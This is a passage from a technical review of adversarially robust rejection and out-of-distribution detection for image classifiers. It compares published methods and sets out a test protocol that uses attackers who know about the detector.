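Neither CARL nor ATRO did well when Pang, Zhang and colleagues tested them in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021). They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of size 8/255, targeting only the label, and set each threshold to reject at most 5% of correct answers. Accuracy on accepted images was 51.7% for CARL and 36.0% for ATRO, compared with 57.3% for adversarial training with a confidence threshold.

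They also measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gets 50%. CARL reached 53.9%, ATRO 65.4% and the confidence threshold 76.8%, so CARL's score was nearly useless even though the attack didn't target it. Pang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and chose the settings themselves, but their explanation is plausible. CARL and ATRO learn when to reject without using the network's confidence, which is already a good signal after adversarial training.

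### Estimating the probability of the true class

Pang and colleagues start from the fact that a network's class probabilities add up to one. If the network assigns its chosen label a probability above 1/2, the true class has a probability above 1/2 when that label is right and below 1/2 when it is wrong. For example, if the network assigns 70% to "9" and the digit is really a 4, "4" can have at most 30%.

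Anyone who knew the probability the classifier assigned to the true class could therefore reject every wrong answer with confidence above 1/2 and keep every right one. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under attack had an accuracy of 53.6% with no rejection and 57.2% with a confidence threshold that rejected at most 5% of right answers. A threshold on the true class's probability would have raised accuracy to 88.8%.

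A deployed system doesn't know the true class, so Pang and colleagues estimate its probability. A small extra network outputs a factor A between 0 and 1, and the rectified confidence is:

R = A × (probability of the chosen label).

Training adjusts A so that R matches the true class's probability on altered images, whose labels the developer knows. The ideal A is therefore 1 when the chosen label is right, and otherwise the true class's probability divided by the chosen label's. In the example of the 4, if "4" has 14% and "9" has 70%, A should be 0.2, which makes R 0.2 × 70% = 14%.

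An imperfect A requires a higher confidence before the separation holds. Suppose A is off by at most e and the chosen label has probability q. If the label is right, R is at least q(1 − e). If it is wrong, the true class has at most 1 − q, so R is at most 1 − q + qe, or 1 − q(1 − e). Right answers are therefore above 1/2 and wrong ones below it whenever

q > 1 / (2(1 − e)).

The confidence has to exceed 50% with no error, 56% with e = 0.1, and 67% with e = 0.25. An extra network that always outputs 0.5 has an error of at most 0.5, and no confidence is high enough when the error is 0.5.

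In one test, only about half of the attacked images met the condition. In deployment, nobody can tell which images meet it, because calculating e requires the true label. An attacker can also look for altered images on which A is badly wrong.

Rectified confidence loses most of its benefit when the true class's probability has to be estimated. Under the same kind of attack, it raised accuracy on accepted images to 58.4%, about one percentage point above the ordinary threshold's result. Knowing the true class's probability perfectly would have added more than 30 points. Sharpening the probabilities that A learns from raised accuracy under attack to 61.1%, but lowered accuracy on accepted unaltered images from 86.9% to 85.2%.

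Even the one-point gain may depend on the attack. When Chen and colleagues attacked the score as well as the label, adversarial training with rectified confidence had an error of 51.2% on CIFAR-10 with free rejection, compared with 50.0% for a plain confidence threshold.

### Checking the neighbours of each input

Chen and colleagues propose consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), which rejects an input if a small further change would alter its label. CPR turns the distance rule into a practical test for any existing network. It takes a few small gradient steps from the input, within a fixed radius, to make the original label less likely, then checks whether the label has changed by the last step.

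CPR doesn't change the training, so its results show how much a developer can gain by training for correct labels and adding the rejection rule afterwards.

In the table below, every method rejected about 5% of correctly labelled validation images, and rejecting an altered image did not count as an error. All the networks were trained with alterations of up to 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predictions for an image and its altered version.

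| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 89.5% | 53.9% | 88.2% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 84.9% | 47.1% | 87.4% |
| CCAT | 72.3% | 91.2% | 54.7% | 94.5% |
| Rectified confidence | 51.2% | 88.7% | 55.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 43.3% | 82.9% | 44.2% | 85.3% |
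| TRADES, CPR | 42.9% | 78.1% | 38.0% | 81.3% |

Chen and colleagues report a gain of at least 7.3% on CIFAR-10. This is the relative reduction in total robust loss compared with the best competing method, from 0.849 to 0.787, when tested at 16/255 (twice the training budget) with a ramp rejection loss. At the training budget, the reduction was at least 12.8%. At 16/255, for more than three quarters of the images, either an attacker could still get a wrong label accepted or the classifier was already in error before the attack.

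### Better accuracy, worse ranking

The July 2026 benchmark by Sournac and colleagues tests whether a more robust network also has a more useful score, which matters if a developer trains for correct labels and thresholds the score. They trained a large and a smaller network design on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). They ran each training method with four recipes for varying the training images and three random seeds. Within each comparison, only the training objective and its settings differed. They tested on unaltered images, images attacked by AutoAttack at 8/255, and images with 15 common corruptions such as blur and fog.

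Their main measure of rejection is AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. Inputs are accepted one at a time, starting with the most certain, and the AUGRC is the average share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong as coverage goes from 0 to 100%. Lower is better. For a network that mislabels 20% of its inputs, a score that ranks every right answer first gives an AUGRC of 2%, because no errors are accepted until coverage passes 80%. A useless score gives 10%, because accepted errors build up steadily from the start.

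The measure combines accuracy and ranking. For an error rate r,

AUGRC = r²/2 + (1 − AUROC) × r × (1 − r).

A network can therefore lower its AUGRC by making fewer mistakes, even if it gets worse at flagging the mistakes it still makes.

The table gives results for the large network on CIFAR-10, averaged over the four recipes. TRADES-AWP adds harmful changes to the network's weights during training so that the network learns to tolerate them. IKL-AT does the same but uses a different measure of how far an attack moves the prediction. EV-AT is the method Sournac and colleagues propose.

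| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | AUROC, attacked | AUGRC, unaltered | AUGRC, attacked | AUGRC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.5% | 51.6% | 96.7% | 3.2 | 12.5 | 7.85 |
| IKL-AT | 84.0% | 55.8% | 91.6% | 4.2 | 11.8 | 8.00 |
| TRADES-AWP | 85.5% | 55.1% | 93.3% | 3.6 | 11.8 | 7.68 |
| EV-AT | 87.8% | 55.9% | 96.5% | 2.5 | 10.6 | 6.52 |

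IKL-AT was more accurate than plain adversarial training, averaging 69.90% over unaltered and attacked images compared with 68.05%, but its average AUGRC was slightly worse, at 8.00 compared with 7.85. Under attack, IKL-AT had the better AUGRC because it made fewer errors, although it ranked them less well. On unaltered images, its AUGRC was worse because it was slightly less accurate and also ranked its errors less well, which a buyer who looked only at accuracy under attack would miss.

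The pattern does not always hold. On CIFAR-100 with the basic recipe, IKL-AT improved average accuracy from 44.1% to 47.9% and average AUGRC from 19.3 to 17.5. TRADES-AWP raised accuracy to 45.0%, but its AUGRC worsened to 19.8.

A classifier that ranks its inputs poorly must answer fewer of them to stay at a fixed risk. At 5% risk, the CIFAR-10 networks trained with TRADES-AWP, IKL-AT and TRADES-EMFF, a variant that combines evidence from several sets of features, could answer only 26%, 23% and 18% of attacked images, respectively.

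Those coverage figures are probably optimistic. Pang and colleagues point out that AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to change the label. This makes right and wrong answers easier to separate, because the right answers are on unaltered images and nearly all the wrong ones are on altered images. With the basic recipe, plain adversarial training had an AUROC of 97% under AutoAttack but only 78% under a 20-step gradient attack that keeps its changes even when the label stays the same. Pang and colleagues' own method had 84% accuracy on accepted images under AutoAttack but 58% under gradient attacks.

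### Keeping the evidence steady

EV-AT, short for evidential adversarial training, applies adversarial training to an evidential network with Dirichlet parameters α. For each training image, the method:

1. calculates α for the unaltered image;
2. searches within the budget for the change that moves log α furthest, giving new parameters α′;
3. adjusts the network to lower the loss L(α, y) + β × D(log α, log α′).

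The first part of the loss rewards evidence for the true class of the unaltered image and penalizes evidence for the other classes. The second part, D, measures how far the attack moved the evidence, and β sets the weight of D. The system rejects inputs whose average class probabilities have high entropy.

Logarithms are useful here because limiting the change in log α limits the change in both the class probabilities and the total evidence. If an attack moves no value of log α by more than 0.1, the total evidence changes by a factor of at most 1.11, and each class probability by a factor of at most 1.22. The entropy then can't change much, so the decision to accept or reject can flip only for inputs near the threshold. Training reduces how far an attack moves log α, but it doesn't guarantee a limit for a new image.

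CCAT trains the network to become less confident as an image changes, whereas EV-AT trains it to keep the same label and evidence. EV-AT is therefore closer to training for correct labels, but its output also keeps the score stable.

Its average AUGRC of 6.52 was well below the 7.68 of TRADES-AWP, the best of the six earlier methods, and its average accuracy was 71.8% compared with 70.3%. Each training pass took about a third less time than with TRADES-AWP. On CIFAR-100 with the basic recipe, however, IKL-AT had better average accuracy and a better AUGRC. With the smaller network on CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training had a slightly better AUGRC for two of the four recipes.

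Sournac and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without the term that keeps the evidence steady, accuracy under attack fell to about 1%. Without the changes to the network's weights, which IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP also use, the average AUGRC worsened from 6.67 to 8.21. Replacing the attack on the evidence with an ordinary attack on the label barely changed accuracy and improved the AUGRC to 6.38, so the gain doesn't seem to come from training against an attack on the evidence.

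That leaves open how well the score would withstand an attacker who targets it. The tests used AutoAttack and gradient attacks with 20 and 100 steps, and Sournac and colleagues don't describe any of these as targeting the entropy. They used the attack on the evidence only in training.

### Correct labels or rejection?

Training for correct labels is the better choice for a system that must keep answering after small changes. The draft requirement sets a budget of 8/255 and counts a rejection as an error after any change of up to 1/255. For a change of 1/255, CCAT's target for the true class is 34%, so the training pushes the network towards rejections that the requirement forbids. Adversarial training or TRADES with a confidence threshold is a sensible first version. Adding CPR lowers the error further if the system has time for ten extra gradient steps per input. If there is time for only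 one run of the network, EV-AT is worth trying, provided that the developer tests it with attacks aimed directly at its score.

Training for rejection makes more sense when forced rejections do little harm and the attacker may use changes that nobody anticipated. At the face-recognition gate, for example, CCAT's low confidence on unfamiliar changes could be an advantage. CCAT also loses less accuracy on ordinary images than adversarial training does. Low confidence is also reasonable when images of different classes are within the attacker's budget of each other, because no network can label all their altered versions correctly.

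CCAT is also worth considering for inputs from outside the declared domain, which adversarial training for correct labels does not address. In the comparison by Stutz and colleagues, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network accepted three quarters of the altered noise images, while CCAT accepted none. A developer who needs robustness both inside and outside the domain should measure each separately, and compare each candidate with an adversarially trained network whose threshold rejects the same share of ordinary inputs.

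## Testing the flag against an attacker who knows about it

The published tests of EV-AT did not include an attack aimed at its entropy score, and many papers on detectors also leave out this kind of attack. Such tests measure how often a system flags inputs from an attacker who doesn't know about the flag. The draft requirement assumes an attacker who knows the network, the uncertainty score and the threshold, so a supplier has to test with an adaptive attack.

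### Four aims, four measurements

An attacker who knows about the flag could have any of four aims, and each needs its own measurement.

| The attacker wants | Starting input | The attack succeeds if | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confident wrong label | An ordinary input | The system accepts a wrong label | Robust error with detection |
| An out-of-distribution input accepted | An input from an outside source | The system accepts any label | Share of outside inputs accepted after the worst change found |
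| A correct input rejected | An ordinary input that the system labels correctly | The system rejects it | Share rejected, for each size of change |
| A scrambled ranking | A set of ordinary inputs | Wrong answers look more certain than right ones, though no label changes | Selective risk and coverage at the fixed threshold |

To get a wrong label accepted, an attack has to change the label and keep the score on the accepting side of the threshold. An attack that targets only the label may stop just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low and the system rejects the input. An attack that targets only the score may only raise confidence in the correct label. Even if both attacks fail, one that targets the label and the score together may succeed.

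Researchers use "adversarially robust OOD detection" for two different abilities. One is flagging an ordinary image that an attacker has altered. The other is flagging an out-of-distribution image, such as a photograph of an animal the classifier has no class for, even after an attacker has tried to make it look familiar. A detector can be good at only one of these, so a report has to state which one the test measured.

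The scrambled ranking is easy to miss. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and the system accepts 860 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Its selective risk is 20/880, or 2.3%. An attacker then pushes 400 right answers below the threshold and 60 wrong ones above it without changing any predicted labels, so accuracy stays at 90%. The system now accepts 460 right answers and 80 wrong ones, and its selective risk rises to 80/540, or 14.8%.

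The network's accuracy is still 90%, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack. Robust error with detection doesn't rise either. The 60 wrong answers already counted as errors because the system rejected the unaltered versions of those photographs, and the 400 new rejections don't count as errors. A supplier therefore has to report selective risk on attacked inputs separately.

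### Damaging the score without changing a label

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) present an attack that disrupts how a network ranks its predictions by confidence. It lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in incorrect ones. If the change to an image would alter the predicted label, the attack uses a smaller change. They tested it on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and measured selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage.

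EfficientNetB0, one of their networks, labels 77.67% of these images correctly, and its average selective risk without an attack was 6.9%. An attacker with full knowledge of the network raised this to 55.3% with changes of at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 grey levels. Ranking the answers at random would give 22.3%, and the worst possible ranking, with every wrong answer above every right one, would give 55.8%, so the attack almost completely reversed the ranking. Almost all of the 20% most confident answers would have been wrong.

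Some of these changes are too small to be stored in an 8-bit image file. Larger changes worked even when the attacker could see only the network's labels and had to design the changes using ten substitute networks. With changes limited to 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, the average selective risk was 30.1% for EfficientNetB0 and 45.7% for a ResNet50, which had the same design as the substitutes.

The attacker usually has to know which of the classifier's answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that he could use another accurate model to find out, or that he might not need to know. For example, someone who wanted to bankrupt a lender could raise the classifier's confidence in every loan approval and lower it in every refusal, regardless of which applicants would repay.

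Ensembles helped against the smallest changes. The table gives the average selective risk for ResNet50 ensembles that use their members' average confidence as the score, when the attacker knows every member.

| Largest change (scale 0 to 1) | One network | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| 0.0005 | 26.9% | 17.7% | 15.5% | 13.4% |
| 0.005 | 55.5% | 53.3% | 52.3% | 51.1% |

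With a perturbation budget of 0.0005, ten networks halved the risk, but that budget is only about an eighth of a grey level. At 0.005, ten networks lowered the risk by only about four percentage points, while requiring ten times the computation.

Attacking a different score sometimes did more damage than attacking the one the system uses. SelectiveNet is a classifier with a separate output trained to decide which inputs to reject. On CIFAR-10, one version had an error rate of 0.67% among the images it accepted. With changes of up to 0.005, an attack on the rejection output raised this to 7.72%. An attack on the ordinary class confidence raised it to 8.29%, even though SelectiveNet doesn't use that confidence to decide what to reject. With Monte Carlo dropout, at the same limit, attacking the confidence from a single ordinary run also did more damage than attacking the entropy over many runs.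 A tester who attacks only the deployed score can therefore underestimate the risk.

### Does adversarial training protect the score?

Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection, but they tested only one such network. It was trained with AdvProp, which uses altered images mainly to improve recognition of ordinary ones. With changes of up to 0.0005, its average selective risk was 14.5%, compared with 29.2% for the conventionally trained version. With changes of up to 0.005, both networks' risks were above 55%.

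Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, tested 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench and argued that adversarial training should protect the uncertainty score against attacks that raise it as well as attacks that lower it. Entropy is highest near a decision boundary, and adversarial training makes it harder to push an input there, so it should also be harder to raise the entropy.

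Their argument about false certainty is less direct. Suppose there are two classes, the true probability of class A for some input is z, and an attacker can move the network's probability by β in either direction. They proved that adversarial training then settles on this probability for A:

α = z − β(2z − 1).

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, α is 0.74, while ordinary training would give 0.9. The robust network's certainty starts lower, so an attacker has to raise it further to reach any given level.

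This makes false certainty harder to produce but doesn't rule it out. In the same example, an attacker who can move the probability by 0.2 can raise it from 0.74 to 0.94, above the true 0.9. The proof also assumes two classes, unlimited data and training that reaches its equilibrium. Ledda and colleagues describe their theory as a compass for further research.

Their experiments searched for the lowest and highest entropy that an attacker could give each of 8,000 images per dataset. They set aside one network whose design makes gradient attacks unreliable. For the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks, the average gap between the two entropies ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 at a budget of 8/255. For the eight ImageNet networks, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 at 4/255. In natural-logarithm units, the highest possible entropy is 2.3 for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 6.9 for ImageNet's 1,000. All the networks were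 adversarially trained, so the experiments don't show how much worse a conventional network would do.

Accuracy under attack was a poor predictor of the size of this gap. Two CIFAR-10 networks with similar accuracy under attack (63.4% and 63.9%) had average gaps of 0.47 and 0.92. On ImageNet, the attack that lowered entropy left four of the eight networks overconfident. One of these four had been well calibrated before the attack but was overconfident by 28 percentage points under it.

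Ledda and colleagues also tried to make out-of-distribution images look familiar. They mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 from ten classes absent from the networks' training data, then altered the unfamiliar images to lower their predictive entropy. Before the attack, the AUROC for telling the two groups apart was between 82% and 84% for all six networks. With a perturbation size of 8/255, it fell to between 64% and 68% for five of them. For the sixth, which also had the widest entropy gap, it fell to 35%, so the unfamiliar images tended to look more familiar than the CIFAR-10 ones.

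Even before any attack, five of the six networks separated handwritten digits from ordinary images less well than they separated the unseen classes, although the digits look nothing like the training photographs. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads probability across its classes, and a network can assign a high probability to one class even when the input is unlike anything in its training data.

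None of these experiments tested for confident wrong labels. The attack that lowers entropy makes the network more confident in whatever label it already gives, which does no harm if that label is right. Adversarially trained networks still need to be tested for confident wrong labels, since half the CIFAR-10 images counted as errors when Chen and colleagues attacked the label and the confidence together.

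### Detectors tested without an informed attacker

The need for such tests has been clear for years. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied ten published detectors and defeated all of them with attacks designed to evade them. They concluded that the properties researchers had considered intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. Five years later, most of the implausible claims in Tramèr's audit still came from testing with attacks that ignored the detector.

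A detector can fail even when the attacker ignores it. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 detectors that add a score to an already trained network. They altered ordinary images to change the network's label, without trying to fool the detectors, and checked whether the detectors flagged the altered images. They judged the performance of all 16 inadequate.

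On ImageNet, with a ResNet50 network and a standard multi-step gradient attack at 4/255, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 6%. An uninformative score would get 50%, so these detectors rated the attacked images as more familiar than nearly all the ordinary images. The attack continued after the label had changed, which made the network very confident in the wrong class. Flagging images that score as too familiar might catch this attack, but an attacker could then stop once the score looked normal.

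One detector was an exception against that multi-step attack but not against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The detector measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average. Its AUROC was 99.95% against the multi-step attack and 49.18% against DeepFool, so a paper that reported only the first result would have made it look nearly perfect.

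If a detector misses attacks that ignore it, it will also fail against an informed attacker, who can use those same attacks. Even if it catches them, it may still fail against an informed attacker, as the layer-based detector by Yun and colleagues did.

The evidence for the detector in *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, June 2026) is limited in this way. The detector combines a network trained to recognize types of attack with measures of how much the classifier's output varies over ten slightly modified copies of an image. An evidential network turns those measures into a decision. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the detector's AUROC was 92.1%. Its AUROC was 94.2% against the multi-step attack, which was included in its training, but only about 84% to 86% against AutoAttack and two other attacks it had not been trained on.

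Boughdiri and colleagues assume an attacker with complete access to the target model, but the attacks they report are aimed at the classifier. None is designed to change the label while keeping the classifier's output stable across the modified copies. The results therefore show that AEGIS recognizes many familiar attacks and somewhat fewer unfamiliar ones, but not whether it resists an informed attacker. Boughdiri and colleagues also say they trained the final six-class network only on clean images, but they don't explain how it learned to identify the five classes of attack.

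### A batch detector tested with an informed attacker

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who knew about its detector. USAD decides whether a batch of inputs, taken as a whole, differs from a reference set of clean inputs. It compares how widely each group's features spread and how much each input's features vary when USAD adds random noise to the input. To set the threshold, it repeatedly shuffles the two groups together and records how large a difference arises by chance. The design limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches.

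USAD detected every batch of ten attacked CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation size of 4/255 when the attack was not designed to evade it. The best competing method detected 75.2%. Zhou and colleagues then used an attack that raised the classification error while keeping USAD's statistic close to its normal value. USAD's detection rate fell to 81.8% for batches of ten, but was 99.8% for batches of 20 and 100% for batches of 30 or more. With the measure of spread alone, the detection rate for batches of ten fell from 100% to 18.6%. These rates are upper limits because a better attack could lower them.

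Each of these batches contained only attacked images, but an attacker can easily mix in clean ones. Under the standard attack, USAD detected 90% of 50-image batches containing 20 attacked images and 35% of those containing 10. The detection rate approaches the false alarm rate as the number of attacked images in a batch falls. Zhou and colleagues ran this test with an attack that wasn't designed to evade the detector, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker adapts to the detector and also mixes in clean images.

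USAD can warn an operator that someone is sending many altered inputs. It can't justify a weaker requirement for individual flagged inputs, because it doesn't guarantee to identify which inputs in a batch were altered. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer could send one altered photograph among 49 clean ones. USAD also needs a separate allowance for false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per batch, 1,000 clean inputs in batches of ten would cause about five.

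### Uncertainty estimates in reasoning models

Equivalent tests for language models start from a less stable score. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of estimating confidence from a model's answers alone. In four reasoning models, asking for a stated confidence or rewording the question did little better than asking the same question several times and measuring agreement. Some changes to the prompt format made the answers vary much more, even though the question stayed the same.

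Biéchy and colleagues used those changes to improve calibration and did not study attackers. But their results suggest that anyone who controls the wording of a prompt has some control over the score. A test should therefore vary the wording and format of prompts, using a threshold set beforehand on ordinary prompts.

### The test, in order

1. *Fix the threshold on clean data.* The supplier chooses it on a separate validation set and doesn't change it after seeing any attack. An AUROC can't replace this step. In the tests by Lorenz and colleagues, the top class probability had an AUROC of 86.9% against DeepFool on CIFAR-10. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, it still accepted 39.8% of the attacked ones.

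2. *Attack the classifier and the rejection rule together.* The attack should look for inputs that get a wrong label and also pass the threshold. Separate attacks should cover the other three aims. The SelectiveNet result is a reason to try several targets, including the ordinary class confidence when the system uses another score. If the system uses random copies or random noise, the tester should repeat each trial, since one lucky rejection proves little.

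3. *Take the worst case for each input.* An input counts as an error if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose three attacks succeed on 200, 180 and 150 of 1,000 images. If they all succeed on the same images, the error is 20%, but if they succeed on different ones it is 53%. Averaging the three rates would give 17.7%, which is too low in either case.

4. *Report what happens to clean inputs.* The report should give the share of unaltered inputs that the system rejects and the share that it mislabels. It should also give the share that it rejects after very small changes, because a system that rejects almost anything altered can look robust. All these shares should be out of the whole test set, not only the images that the network labels correctly.

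5. *Compare the result with known classifiers at half the budget.* Under Tramèr's theorem, a buyer should compare a claim of 75% on ImageNet at 8/255 with the 59.68% of the best network on RobustBench at 4/255. Such a claim needs a stronger attack before anyone relies on it.

A claim to meet the draft requirement would call for this extra scrutiny. A system that met the requirement would have a robust accuracy of at least 90% at 8/255, while the best classifier in Tramèr's audit had only 79% at 4/255. A supplier who reports a pass has either made a large advance or run a weak test, and the buyer should assume the test was weak until someone has tried hard to break the system.

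### Signs of a weak test

Some faults are visible in the report itself, before anyone repeats the test:

- The description of the attack never mentions the uncertainty score or the threshold. The attacker may have "full access" to the classifier and still be ignoring the detector.
- The attack does less damage as the budget grows. A larger budget includes every smaller change, so the true worst case can't improve. In one of Galil and El-Yaniv's dropout tests, the average selective risk was 62.4% at 0.005 but only 44.5% at 0.05, because their one-step attack overshot.
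- The test relies on a one-step attack. Lorenz and colleagues advise against this. On CIFAR-10, their one-step attack succeeded 59% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the multi-step attack.
- Altered images made on a different network do more damage than a direct attack. This suggests that the direct attack is getting poor gradients. The network that Ledda and colleagues set aside had the smallest entropy gap of all, at 0.15, but its lowest known accuracy under attack came from images made on another network.
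- The detector trained on the same attacks that the test uses, and the report gives no results for others.
- The only results are for a small network on CIFAR-10. Lorenz and colleagues recommend adding ImageNet, where the images are closer to those that a deployed system would receive.
- The report gives an AUROC or an average over attacks, but no error rate at a fixed threshold.

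## Certifying that the flag cannot be switched off

Attacks can show that a flag fails but cannot show that it holds. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein broke two published defences of out-of-distribution detectors with better-adapted attacks in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2021). A certified guarantee puts an upper limit on the confidence that any change to a given input within the budget can produce. If that limit is below the acceptance threshold, no such change can switch the flag off.

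Sheikholeslami and colleagues certify their detector for altered versions of ordinary images. Images from outside sources, which belong to none of the classes, need separate certificates.

### Bounding confidence over a box

If an attacker can change each colour value in an image by up to ε, each value lies in an interval. Bitterwolf and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which passes these intervals through the network one layer at a time. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its highest value is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9 and its lowest is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1. A ReLU turns negative values into 0, so the next layer receives an interval from 0 to 0.9.

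At the last layer, the method calculates D_kl, an upper limit on how far the logit of class k can exceed the logit of class l anywhere in the box. The confidence then can't exceed

the largest value, over classes k, of 1 / (sum over l of e^(−D_kl)).

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e^(−1)), or 23%.

The true maximum may be much lower than the calculated one, because the calculation treats every unit as reaching its worst value at the same time, and there may be no single image that makes them all do so. The overestimate grows with each layer, so the method works best in shallow networks.

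An ordinary network's limits are too loose to be useful, so Bitterwolf and colleagues train the network to lower them, using a method they call GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection). Each training batch contains 128 ordinary images and 128 outside images from a collection of 50 million photographs. They apply the usual loss to the ordinary images and log(D²/2 + 1) to the outside images, where D is the largest D_kl. They use the logarithm because D can be several orders of magnitude larger than the usual loss. For the chimpanzee photograph that had fooled another classifier after changes of up to 0.01, the trained network's confidence is provably below 22.7%.

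Some of the 50 million photographs belong to CIFAR-10 classes, and forcing low confidence on these also lowers confidence on ordinary images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore tried applying the worst-case loss only to the outside images with the lowest confidence limits, and an ordinary low-confidence loss to the rest. They measured guaranteed AUROC, the chance that the confidence on an ordinary image exceeds the limit for an outside image. With CIFAR-100 as the outside source, applying the worst-case loss to all the outside training images instead of 80% raised the guaranteed AUROC from 42.3% to 54.2% but lowered the AUROC on unaltered images from 85.6% to 70.0%.

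With the 80% setting, the network labelled 90.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. A network that used the same interval method to certify its labels at 2/255 labelled 71.2% correctly. Certifying low confidence on out-of-distribution images therefore reduced accuracy much less than certifying correct labels on ordinary images.

### Giving the proof to a separate detector

Meinke and colleagues leave the main classifier out of the proof altogether. Their system, ProoD, adds a small detector that estimates the probability d that an input is ordinary. If q is the classifier's probability for a label and there are K classes, the combined probability is

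d × q + (1 − d)/K.

The second term spreads the remaining probability evenly over the classes. Since q can't exceed 1, the confidence is at most d + (1 − d)/K. With ten classes, if the detector's d provably stays at or below 0.1, the confidence is at most 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19. This holds even if the attacker makes the main classifier completely certain.

Only the detector needs interval bounds, so the classifier can be any network. The detector has five layers and takes up 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for GOOD's whole network. The detector's last layer has only negative weights, so as an input moves away from the training data and the detector's activations grow, d falls towards 0 and the confidence towards 1/K. This also prevents the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the training data.

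The table compares CIFAR-10 classifiers, using photographed house numbers (SVHN) as the outside images and allowing each pixel to change by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. Outlier exposure trains a network to give every class equal probability on outside images, but it does not account for attacks.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
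| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| GOOD, 80% setting | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

GOOD's worst case could be between 43.4% and 76.8%. ProoD's is between 53.3% and 54.1%, so a stronger attack could lower it by less than one percentage point. ProoD is as accurate as an ordinary classifier, but its guarantee is only slightly better than the 50% that a useless score would get.

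Part of the reason is a setting that favours unaltered images. The detector's training treats ordinary and outside inputs as equally common, which keeps d low even for many ordinary images. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant to the detector's logit. They chose 3 for CIFAR-10, which amounts to assuming that ordinary inputs are about 20 times as common. This raises a certified d of 0.1 to 0.69, and the limit on confidence from 19% to 72%. Without this shift, the detector alone had a guaranteed AUROC of 65.6% on SVHN, but only 72.6% on unaltered images.

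ProoD also works on larger photographs. When classifying nine groups of animals from ImageNet, it had 97.3% accuracy and guaranteed AUROCs of 57.5% for flowers, 65.7% for cars and 67.4% for aircraft.

### Voting over noisy copies

Interval bounds are too loose for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem because it needs only the network's outputs:

1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.
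2. Run the network on the noisy copy and record its label.
3. Repeat this many times and return the label with the most votes.
4. Reject the input if the votes don't show, with high statistical confidence, that one label wins more than half the time.

Suppose the winning label's true share of the votes is p. The result then can't change as long as the image moves by an ℓ2 distance of less than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

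where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. With σ = 0.25, R is 0.06 for p = 0.6, 0.32 for p = 0.9 and 0.58 for p = 0.99. The guarantee exists because the noisy copies of two nearby images largely overlap, so the network sees much the same inputs in both cases.

A system can reject every input for which R is smaller than the budget. Any label an attacker then gets accepted is the one the vote would give the original image, apart from a small chance of sampling error. If that label was wrong, the error remains.

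Smoothing can also protect a flag. If a score between 0 and 1 averages s over the noise, a change of size r can raise that average to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + r/σ). For example, if the top class of an out-of-distribution image has an average probability of 0.30 and σ = 0.25, a change of size 0.1 can raise that probability to at most 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 would still reject the image.

These distances are small compared with the budgets in earlier sections. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values by 1/255 moves the image by 0.22, and changing each by 8/255 moves it by 1.74. With σ = 0.25, a certificate for 1.74 would require the winner to get all but about two votes in a trillion. More noise would lower that requirement but make the images harder to recognize.

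### Smoothing applied to outside images

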